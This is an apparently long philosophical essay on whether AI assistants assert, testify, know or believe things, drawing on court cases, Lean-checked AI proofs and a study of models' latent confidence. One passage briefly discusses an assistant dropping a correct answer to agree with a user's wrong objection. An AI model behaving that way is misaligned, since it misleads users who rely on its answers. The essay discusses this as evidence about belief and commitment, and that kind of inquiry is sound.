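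"Okayama" is ambiguous too, since it names both a city and the prefecture around it. The garden is in both, so the ambiguity is harmless here, but it would matter if the user asked about the population. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the problem is general, even if the conversation usually shows which meaning is intended and most words are less ambiguous. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and many different conventions could govern them. A speaker's intentions help determine which convention applies, as when "boot" means footwear in Canada and part of a car in Britain.

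Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that many things carry content without having intentions. A map can be right or wrong, and people draw conclusions from it and correct it. Leighton also imagines a note saying "It's raining", which somebody scribbled absent-mindedly without meaning to communicate anything. A passer-by can still take it as information about the weather and fetch an umbrella. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that people with intentions draw maps and established what "raining" means. Whether a model's words similarly inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text is a further dispute. Whatever one thinks about inheritance, their conclusion is awkward, because if "The garden is in Kyoto" means nothing when an assistant produces it, then it isn't false either, and the user who ends up in Kyoto has nothing to correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do accept that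 people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs.

Tiehen makes a more limited claim. He leaves open whether models have intentions and argues only that they can't have intentions about other minds, which the Grice and Strawson analysis requires. He says that understanding minds means understanding causes, for instance that fear makes people run away. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he holds that no system can learn what causes what from statistical patterns alone. His example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. We can't tell from the correlation whether prayer brought the rain or whether people prayed because of droughts, which tended to end in rain anyway.

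Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about language models is controversial, and that models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. He attributes their success to a mechanism unlike the human one. There is also some reason to doubt that the limit applies to today's assistants. Their training text includes people's explanations of droughts and prayers as well as records of them. In post-training, a network is also rewarded according to the answers it produces, which is closer to running experiments than to reading records.

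### Does the company stand behind it?

An assertion can belong to someone other than the speaker, in which case it is a proxy assertion. The philosopher Philip Nickel described a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's. If an assistant likewise speaks for the company that runs it, the company can be the one committed to what the assistant says, and the assistant needs no beliefs or interests.

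The proxy view makes sense when an organisation clearly adopts what its machine produces. Green and Michel discuss a police department that implicitly endorses each traffic fine its system issues. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with general-purpose assistants are different, because nobody has adopted the particular answer. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script only relays another person's words, and an assistant that composes its own sentences does more than that. A spokesperson who can improvise makes claims about what the employer thinks, and people can blame the spokesperson for getting this wrong. But to be that kind of spokesperson, a chatbot would need the understanding and mental states that the proxy view was supposed to do without.

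The dilemma may leave out a possibility. A company could commit itself in advance to whatever its assistant tells users, as a bus company does with its timetable, and agree to compensate them for any loss caused by a false answer. Nothing about how language models work prevents this, but it would be very expensive, and companies usually warn users that the assistant makes mistakes.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that proxy accounts leave a gap, where we would normally hold someone responsible but no suitable candidate exists. His main example is "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary home assistant that keeps learning from its owner after purchase, which the manual warns may take a year. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn the oven on at six as agreed, Löhr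 thinks the owner has no complaint against Amazon, because the device is still learning rather than defective, and no engineer controlled or foresaw what it would say.

Löhr adds that this responsibility is personal. If you tell a neighbour that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that neighbour in particular to have a good reason. A company's general duty to sell a decent product doesn't replace this. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots themselves, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

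The Alexa example relies heavily on the manual. Amazon isn't answerable for the weather report largely because it told the buyer not to expect accuracy yet, so the case shows a company declining a commitment it could have made. Lack of control doesn't always excuse people, since a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody foresaw. If Alexa were responsible for the cold dinner, its owner would gain little, because Alexa can't pay for a takeaway and losing the owner's trust doesn't matter to it.

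Courts have had to decide such matters without a settled theory of assertion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected this. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

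The case fits the proxy view well. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, and was in a position to know the right answer. The conversation also took place just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can learn little from the decision about assistants that answer questions on any subject.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered a defamation claim over an output from ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the output falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon established that this was wrong and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. It also held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings that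 ChatGPT could be inaccurate, would not have taken the output as a statement of fact.

In Brandom's terms, this last ground nearly amounts to a finding that OpenAI's warnings had withdrawn the licence to rely on the answer. A warning can do that for a particular claim, as when a friend says "I think it's Okayama, but check," but the argument is less convincing for a blanket warning. A guidebook writer who mentions possible errors in the preface is still telling readers when the tea house is open, and a company that advertises its assistant as useful for research is inviting people to rely on it at least somewhat.

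A German court gave less weight to the machine's part in producing the words. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, because Grok's X account had falsely claimed that taxpayers' money funds the campaign group Campact. The court treated this as a factual claim for which xAI had to answer. Unlike the damages in *Moffatt*, the injunction enforced the part of a speaker's commitment that concerns the claim itself, since it required xAI to stop making the claim, which is close to requiring xAI to withdraw it.

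In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered a mother's claim that a companion chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, and let claims that treated the app as a defective product proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Product liability gives an injured user someone to sue without requiring a court to decide whether anyone asserted anything, since a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty product that makes no claims, such as a kettle.

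A person can also supply the missing commitment by adopting an output as their own. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that someone who publicly asserts a claim should stake some reputation on it. A travel writer who copies an assistant's answer into a guidebook and signs the book has staked their reputation on that answer, and owes readers reasons for "Okayama" like any other author. A user who asked the assistant privately has no such author to ask for reasons.

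### An apology from an assistant

Suppose an assistant says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the user objects that it is Canberra. The assistant agrees, apologises and confirms that the capital is Canberra. Leighton uses an exchange like this to separate two ways of relating to a norm. It is also a good test for the commitment account, because part of asserting a claim is committing to withdraw it if it is refuted.

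For Brandom, a speaker who retracts a claim also gives up whatever depended on it, and nobody may rely on the claim any longer. The assistant's reply has much of this effect within the conversation. If the user next asks how far the capital is from Melbourne, the assistant will normally give the distance from Canberra, because the correction is now part of the text from which the network computes its next words.

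But if the user opens a new conversation and asks the original question, the assistant may answer "Sydney" again. Leighton takes this to show that no real revision occurred. He calls the assistant norm-sensitive, meaning that it uses learned patterns to adjust its outputs to norms. A norm-responsible speaker also recognises its claims as its own commitments and considers itself answerable for them. Leighton regards this as a difference in kind, whereas Williams and Bayne would see a difference of degree. Leighton thinks that models take part in conversation, but that the people who develop, deploy and use them are responsible for what the models say.

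He often argues that an apology is only a statistically probable continuation, but that doesn't settle much, since a description of how a system produces words can leave out what else it is doing. The system's behaviour after a reset is better evidence. If a colleague conceded that Australia's capital was Canberra and then told the next person in the corridor that it was Sydney, we would conclude that the concession had been empty.

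The comparison assumes that both conversations have the same speaker. If the speaker is what Chalmers calls a thread, which belongs to a single conversation, then the thread that apologised made a complete retraction, and a different thread made the later mistake. But a thread is poorly suited to holding commitments, because nobody can return next week to ask it for reasons. If the speaker is instead the network behind all the conversations, people can return to it, but the apology left its weights unchanged, so the network did not make the retraction.

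Persistent memory narrows this gap, because an assistant that stores the correction can use it the next time the same user asks. Leighton replies that retrieving a record is different from owning a commitment, because the system is under no pressure to reconcile its earlier statements with its current ones. An assistant that regularly detected and resolved such conflicts would weaken his case, at least on Brandom's account, which depends on how speakers treat their claims and one another. Leighton also requires self-awareness.

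Suppose instead that the assistant correctly answers "Canberra" and the user insists on Sydney. If the assistant apologises just as readily and switches, its earlier apology was a response to an objection, not to having been wrong. How often models give way like this bears on commitment as well as on whether they have beliefs. A speaker who takes on a duty to give reasons has to defend a claim against a bad challenge and drop it after a good one, so an assistant that defends "Canberra" with evidence meets this duty better than one that always agrees.

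Even a well-founded retraction from an assistant reaches only one person. A newspaper that withdraws a story prints a correction for the readers who saw the original. When the assistant apologises about Sydney, the apology goes only to the user, who already knew the answer. Others who received the same wrong answer get no correction unless the company sends one.

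## Does the knowledge belong to the people who wrote the training text?

Even if nobody takes responsibility for an assistant's reply, people wrote the pages from which its network learned to link the Koraku-en Garden to Okayama. Many of them knew where the garden was. Perhaps the knowledge is theirs and the assistant only passes it on, as a library does, and nobody thinks a library knows what is in its books.

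### Language models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and the printing press. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on Cosma Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, defines the term. People have always passed on what they know through speech, drawings and demonstrations, and a cultural technology changes how they do it, as writing and sound recording did. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Gopnik, Shalizi, Henry Farrell and James Evans argued that large models are primarily a technology of this kind, which lets people use information others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents.

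Unlike a printing press, which only repeats what someone has written, a language model also produces new text. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains this by noting that much of human culture follows formulas, from oral epics to scientific papers. A model learns these formulas and fills them in. In one slide, Shalizi describes an output as all wrong about him but "100% right about a lot of people like me". He thinks that users who believe they are dealing with an artificial intelligence are really in a social relation with everyone who wrote the source texts.

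This relation is literal, because researchers with access to a model and its training data can estimate how much each document influenced a particular output. But a document can influence a sentence without its writer knowing that the sentence is true. The output about Shalizi was wrong even though the people who wrote about others like him may have made no mistakes.

### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

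In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald give the library view a more precise form, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models are cultural technologies, which transmit information but do not create it, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare" in a manuscript, the word has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because an agent produced it directly. The same word in a printed copy has derivative meaning, because it refers to the poet through a chain of causes that connects it to the manuscript. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so if a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare. By definition, only agents produce basic meaning, so if bibliotechnism is right, any meaning in a model's output must be derivative.

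Copying can't be the whole explanation, since models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald build up to their answer through a series of simpler programs:

1. One program picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but the string as a whole has none. If "Shakespeare was born in 1564" happens to come out, it is like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.
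2. Another program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the names in it with other names. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. The words inherit their meanings from the text, and the sentence inherits its structure from the original.
3. A program that preserves only grammar can still produce nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail".
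4. A language model preserves more than grammar. It learns from text that people can understand, and it nearly always produces text that people can understand. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model's new sentences are derivatively meaningful, because the words come from people's writing and the way the model combines them depends on that writing being intelligible. This is a good answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argued that outputs mean nothing without the right intentions. On this account, the intentions were those of the people who wrote the training text.

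However, this account explains only meaning. Lederman and Mahowald point out that "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible but false, so a process can preserve intelligibility without preserving truth. Learning that a sentence inherited its meaning from thousands of well-informed authors doesn't give a reader reason to believe it.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. The output described a "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. But nobody who wrote the training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre,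 so the name can't have inherited this reference from them. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem is even clearer when a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, since nobody could have referred to those parts before.

A defender of bibliotechnism could look for other people whose intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

- **The raters who help with post-training.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that a network could do the task well enough without post-training, and its output would seem just as meaningful.
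- **The developers.** The maker of a thermometer intends each reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought about. But suppose one team builds a network to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same network as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same output had meaning only in the second case.
- **The user.** The person who wrote the prompt may intend the name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
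- **The reader.** They find this the most promising reply, but it may make too many things meaningful. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not be using the English word.

On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for someone, so the problem disappears if the model itself has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count novel reference as "some evidence" that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They use these terms in the undemanding sense of the interpretationists, who attribute such states on the basis of behaviour. In this sense, spiders and fish may have them too. Lederman and Mahowald are sceptical that language models are conscious. They also have some sympathy for the view that bibliotechnism holds for most outputs and that the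 invented names don't refer to anything.

That last option seems better than it first looks. Most of the description of Marion Starlight also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. A person who invented the name could tell us which man they had in mind. A model would also answer if asked, but it might not have settled on either man before then. If its answers to many follow-up questions consistently fitted Robespierre, the case for an intention would be stronger.

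### Two facts that nobody put together

The library view explains both the meaning and the knowledge in "Okayama" well, since the output repeats what many authors knew. It is harder to say whose knowledge an output contains when it combines things that different people knew.

Suppose a gardener mentioned in a club newsletter that she planted the pine by the pond in 1952, and a carpenter wrote in his memoirs that he built the tea house by the gate in 1957. They never met or read each other's work, both have since died, and nobody else ever compared the two dates. A user asks an assistant whether the pine or the tea house has been in the garden longer. The assistant correctly answers that the pine has, by five years, although nobody had written or believed this before.

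The gardener knew one date and the carpenter knew the other. Logicians say that a group has "distributed knowledge" of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge, and in this sense the two knew that the pine came first. But a group can have distributed knowledge of something that none of its members knows. The gardener and the carpenter also couldn't tell anyone anything as a group, in Fricker's sense, because they had made no joint commitment. Popper, who counted unread logarithm tables as objective knowledge, could say that the answer was already implicit in the two documents. Even if that is right, a reader in a library would still have to find both documents and compare them.

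Here the network did the comparing, so neither author can take credit or blame for that part. The gardener is responsible if she misremembered the year, but not if the network gets the subtraction wrong.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, offer some support for the view that the network's contribution is knowledge too. They reply to critics who think a model can't know about the world because it has never seen or touched anything. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, they argue that existing knowledge can be as good a source of evidence as direct experience, and that texts contain an immense amount of human knowledge. A historian who had never visited the garden could work out from the two documents that the pine came first, and would then both believe and know it. Gomes and Shyam's argument shows that a model's lack of senses doesn't prevent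 it from knowing things, but they treat knowledge as justified true belief, and the argument leaves open whether the model believes anything.

It also matters how the network arrived at the answer. It may have used the two dates, or it may have produced a likely sentence because trees in old gardens tend to be older than the tea houses. In the second case, the answer was right only by luck. Lederman and Mahowald asked whether the output would change if the training text were gibberish. We can adapt their question to tell the two cases apart by asking whether the output would change if the gardener had written "1962". If the network would then have answered that the tea house came first, its answer depended on what the gardener knew. Experimenters could test this by changing dates in the documents they use to train a small network.

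### When the sources disagree

Suppose that a tourist leaflet wrongly dates the tea house to 1947, and thirty websites copy the leaflet. That date would make the tea house older than the pine. A careful reader in a library could notice that the websites all depend on one leaflet, and that the memoirist built the tea house himself. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that agreement among independent witnesses confirms a claim more than agreement that comes from a common source.

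Pre-training makes no such distinction. A network trained on thirty-one documents that give 1947 and one that gives 1957 will probably treat 1947 as the likelier continuation. Reynolds expects text-trained models to preserve widespread patterns more consistently than the identity and origin of particular records. That would also explain why a model can write competently about a subject and still invent quotations and lists of authors. But a reader who wants to settle the date of the tea house needs to know who gave each date and how they found out.

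Disagreement also makes it harder to say that the knowledge belongs to "the authors", because some of them would reject whichever date the assistant gives. The knowledge might belong only to the authors who were right. But if the assistant gives the correct date because that date happened to be more common in the training text, the carpenter's knowledge reached the user partly by luck.

### Inheriting the products of testimony

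Reynolds proposes a condition for when a model does more than repeat what was common in its training text. An output is "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what a system produces, or whether people accept, correct or withdraw the output. A model can inherit answerability from its training text if the people behind the text corrected their claims against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive data selection and training. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. For example, the leaflet's publisher might read the carpenter's memoirs and print a new edition with the right date, but the correction survives only if it changes what the trained network produces.

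Text that a model produces therefore doesn't express knowledge just because it derives from human text. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, which can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of careful measurements. Propagandists also revise their work, but according to how the audience responds or what the party wants. Bibliotechnism doesn't distinguish propaganda from careful measurements, since propaganda is as intelligible as a laboratory report.

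Even a well-corrected body of text doesn't cover events that happen later. If the tea house burns down tonight, the fire can't change a network whose training is over, but an assistant that searches the web can find the news. Reynolds calls this kind of connection live answerability.

Reynolds concludes that a text-trained model inherits people's testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier. Its training text is full of things that people told one another, including the gardener's remark to her club. But unlike a person giving testimony, the model does not take responsibility for what it passes on. The user is a little like Fricker's eavesdropping gallery visitor, except that the visitor can see who is talking.

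This account is plausible and stricter than bibliotechnism, but Reynolds has not yet tested it on real models. The paper describes experiments that could count against it, such as checking whether access to records helps only with questions that records can answer. The account is also hard to apply to a single answer, because a user who reads "1957" can't tell whether a correction survived training or the right date was more common.

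### A result that nobody had

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The conjecture held that, on a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to get from one corner to any other is at most some fixed polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions. The proof constructs shapes for which this number grows faster than any polynomial.

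Before this, nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls that he ran an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that some researchers expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports a second case from the same week, in which Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about which quantities a computer can calculate quickly.

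These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only transmit existing information. A model has now solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve, though in March 2026 Shalizi was still contrasting generative AI with "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the work. Those researchers may deserve some of the credit, but that wouldn't make the result belong to the people who wrote the training text.

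A defender of the library view could reply that the disproof follows from definitions and axioms that mathematicians had already written down. But in that sense, mathematicians already had distributed knowledge of the answer in 2010, while they were working together to find it, and they now have distributed knowledge of every theorem that nobody has proved yet. The idea that the two authors knew the answer between them had some appeal in the example of the pine and the tea house. In mathematics, though, working out what follows from existing knowledge can be enormously difficult, and it is most of the achievement.

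The people who wrote the training text may not be the only source of the model's skill. Reynolds discusses training in which developers reward a network when its output passes a test or a proof checker. Part of such a network's ability comes from the results of these checks, which no author wrote.

The other half of bibliotechnism, that models have no beliefs, is less affected. Popper's imaginary computer also prints figures that nobody had before, and we don't conclude that it believes them. A new construction in mathematics usually involves names for new objects, which seems to raise the Marion Starlight problem again. But a bibliotechnist can more easily argue here that the name gets its reference from the familiar words in its definition, because a mathematical definition can pick out exactly one object.

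### What a proof checker supplies

The disproof passed Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Huiberts writes that she has not looked at the proof, but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Mathematicians have long accepted results they haven't checked, usually because they trust the author or the journal, but here Huiberts relies on the certificate instead.

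Under the truth-telling standard, a proof checker provides good grounds. The author's sincerity doesn't matter if the steps are valid, because a proof is still a proof even if its author thought it was nonsense. A committed author also has less to do, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check without asking the author to defend each step.

But the formal statement given to the checker has to match what people take the theorem to be. Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a proof assistant such as Lean establishes the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type of natural numbers, which includes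 zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, so somebody would soon discover the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass. This mattered in practice when OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and for about 38 the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

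Someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics therefore has to compare the formal statement with the ordinary one. This is often easy for an expert, but Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. Most readers will have to take the expert's word that the two versions match. Vouching for that match is a much smaller task than vouching for the whole proof, and is similar to certifying that a translated contract means the same thing as the original.

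The older arrangements still matter where there is no certificate. Three papers from the October release, none with Lean code, contained a sign error. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that three proofs were withdrawn within days and that 14 others needed repairs. A public record of changes lets readers find out about such corrections.

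## Do language models have beliefs?

Mathematicians can accept the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without asking whether the OpenAI model that produced it believed it, because Lean checked the steps. We have no such check for the assistant's answer "Okayama". If the assistant believed that the garden was in Okayama, we could expect it to give other answers consistent with this one and to keep its answer when given a bad objection, as a friend would. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can believe anything, partly because they disagree about what a belief is.

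### Three accounts of belief

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) arranges the main theories of belief by how much they require of a believer's inner workings. Dispositionalist theories require little. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, you believe something if you tend to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. A friend who wants to see the garden and believes it is in Okayama will buy a train ticket there. Her buying the ticket is a sign of the belief only because she wants to go, so on this view a model needs something like desires as well. An assistant that books trains has more ways to act on a belief about the garden than one that only answers questions.

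Eric Schwitzgebel, another dispositionalist, counts tendencies to have conscious experiences as part of belief, perhaps a tendency to feel surprised on finding the garden somewhere else. On his account, a model that behaved and reasoned like a believer but had no experiences would be a borderline case.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system believes whatever an interpreter has to suppose it believes in order to make good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view to characters in Smallville, a simulated village in which each resident is a program that consults a language model and keeps its goals and observations in a text file. One resident's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident then invited everyone in the village and asked what activities they would like. These conversations would be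 hard to explain without mentioning the party.

It can be too easy to interpret a system as having beliefs, since one could also say that a thermometer believes the room is warm. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. We already understand a thermometer completely without attributing beliefs to it.

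Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that has a content, such as that the garden is in Okayama, and plays the right role in the system. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for an internal state to represent something: it has to carry information about the thing, and the system has to use that information. Suppose a state in a network varies with whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If researchers erase this information and the network starts producing "the keys is", then the network was using it. To count as a representation, a state must also be capable of being wrong, as the belief about the garden would be if the garden were elsewhere.

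The obvious candidate for a Smallville resident's belief is a sentence in its file. An ordinary assistant may have no such file, so a representationalist has to look for its beliefs in the network's internal activity.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can settle the matter without looking inside or choosing a theory of belief. The part of their argument that concerns belief is short:

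1. ChatGPT answers our questions, and on many topics it does so reliably and correctly.
2. If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has some knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows something believes it.

They offer this as an argument from evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, although an innocent man could be standing there. They accept that something could likewise answer questions without having a mind. They think a sceptic has to identify a specific feature that we have and language models lack, and show why its absence matters.

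They also imagine someone called Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that we constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, which is why teachers set tests. They say that if Claude knows some geography, its success makes sense and Adam can expect more correct answers, but if it knows nothing, the success looks like an unexplained fluke.

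This last step is too quick. Pre-training explains why "Madrid" is probable after a question about the capital of Spain, and it gives Adam reason to expect correct answers about other capitals. A sceptic can therefore explain the success and predict more of it without mentioning knowledge. Cappelen and Dever would answer that describing the mechanism doesn't rule out knowledge, any more than describing neurons does. That is true, but knowledge is then no longer the only possible explanation of the success.

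They suggest one way a model might come to have beliefs, and call it "Saying-to-Believing". Training gives ChatGPT an inclination to say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and it believes this because it is inclined to say it. The inclination is also its evidence for the belief. They compare this inclination to our sense of grammar. We can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and we rightly trust this feeling because long exposure to the language produced it.

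The comparison is weak in one respect, because what counts as grammatical English depends on how people speak and write it, while Mongolia's capital doesn't depend on what people write about it. When we read and hear English sentences, we are trained on the very thing we are judging. An inclination learned from text is good evidence about Mongolia's capital only if the writers were mostly right, and the inclination would seem the same if they were wrong.

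Saying-to-Believing also makes it hard for a model to say anything it doesn't believe. If a user instructs the assistant to play a lost tourist, it becomes inclined to say that the garden is in Kyoto, and we must conclude that either its belief has changed or some inclinations don't count as beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call their proposal a toy model, and they could add conditions to handle such cases.

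The most serious objection to the view that models have beliefs concerns stability. A student's correct answer is good evidence of belief because she can normally also answer the same question in different words, draw conclusions from the answer, and act on it. Millière and Buckner report an objection from Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein that models' outputs vary too much with the prompt to suggest stable beliefs. Cappelen and Dever point out that people are erratic too, and that children who make things up still have minds. This is a fair defence against the claim that mistakes prove the absence of belief, but it doesn't show that a model's answers are consistent with one another in the way a believer's are, which researchers can measure.

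### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used three kinds of case:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a real patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
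- **Werewolf.** The model reads part of a game in which some players secretly have the role of werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one.
- **Survey experiments.** The model reads about two versions of a social science survey and judges which one produced the higher average result.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about each case to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In three questions, the model estimated how likely something was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four levels of risk, each described in three ways. At one level, for example, the model was told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%, told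 that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that won nine points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. A person who cared only about the average result would give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind the answers about each case lies a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assume that the probability the model reports scatters around z. For a yes-or-no decision a, where a = 1 means yes, their formula is:

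logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The number β, which must be positive, describes how sharply the decision depends on z, and α sets the point at which the model switches from no to yes. Each question has its own α and β, but they are the same for all patients, so only z can explain why the model treats two patients differently.

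Suppose that for one screening question α is 4.4 and β is 2 (these figures are invented). If a patient's z is 0.20, then logit(z) is about −1.39 and the right-hand side is 4.4 − 2.77 = 1.63. That corresponds to a probability of 84%, so the model will probably recommend screening. If z is 0.05, the right-hand side is −1.49 and the probability is 18%. The model becomes more likely than not to recommend screening when z rises above about 0.10.

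They estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

They scored the predictions in two ways. Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, counting only pairs that the model answered differently. If the model screens the first patient above and not the second, the predictions of 84% and 18% are in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5. R² is the share of the squared error that the predictions remove, compared with always predicting the average answer. With one yes and one no, the average is 0.5 and the squared errors add up to 0.5. The two predictions are off by 0.16 and 0.18, and the squares of these errors add up to about 0.06, so R² is about 88%.

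For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60 to 90%. Weaker models did much worse, and performance broadly followed general ability. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. When Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two ways of describing the risk and applied it to the third, or from two kinds of case and applied it to the remaining kind, R² for the best models was still roughly 60 to 80%.

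The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Goldstein and Levinstein had this kind of instability in mind, and it had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

The results also bear on an objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that none of the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. For instance, a reported probability depends partly on chance because the model samples its words at random. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy reading of z, which lets them estimate how good a reading it is. For the best models, the reported number alone gave over 90% of the predictive success achievable with all the other answers combined.

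They acknowledge that a sceptic "could certainly accept all of" their results and still deny that the models believe anything. One could make the sceptic's case with a simple risk calculator. A program that computed a patient's chance of kidney disease from a formula, and compared it with whatever threshold the user set, would fit this pattern almost perfectly, but nobody would say that it believes the patient is ill.

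An interpretationist can answer as Dennett did about the thermometer. We understand the calculator better by reading its formula than by giving it beliefs. Nobody has such a short formula for how a language model judges kidney patients, Werewolf players and survey experiments, and the hidden number lets an observer predict its decisions in all three. This answer seems good for now, though it would be weaker if researchers found a simple mechanism behind the decisions. Dispositionalists could also count the results in favour of belief, but they would want to know what the model desires, since the prompt supplied all the goals in the experiment.

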